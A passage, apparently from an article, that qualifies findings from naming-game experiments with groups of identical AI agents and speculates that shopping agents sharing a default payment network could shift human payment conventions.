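These figures don't transfer to people. Every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, so what moved one was likely to move the rest, whereas in a town some people would switch at once and others never would. Each agent also remembered only five encounters (three in the groups of 48), and in the naming-game model a short memory reduces the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention. The agents met at random, so no close-knit neighbourhood could keep the old convention going. The conventions were letters, and nobody had grown up using them or paid taxes with them.

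The results matter most where agents become parties to a human convention. Mukherjee suggests that agents may prefer cheap state-backed payment networks, such as Brazil's Pix or India's UPI, to cards. If agents made a third of the purchases at a shop and all chose the same network, the shop would have reason to accept it whatever its human customers preferred. Whoever set the agents' default would then control a committed minority without having to persuade its members or keep them motivated. So far this is only a possibility. It would be shown if a payment method fell out of common use among people after agents had abandoned it, in towns where nobody had campaigned against it.
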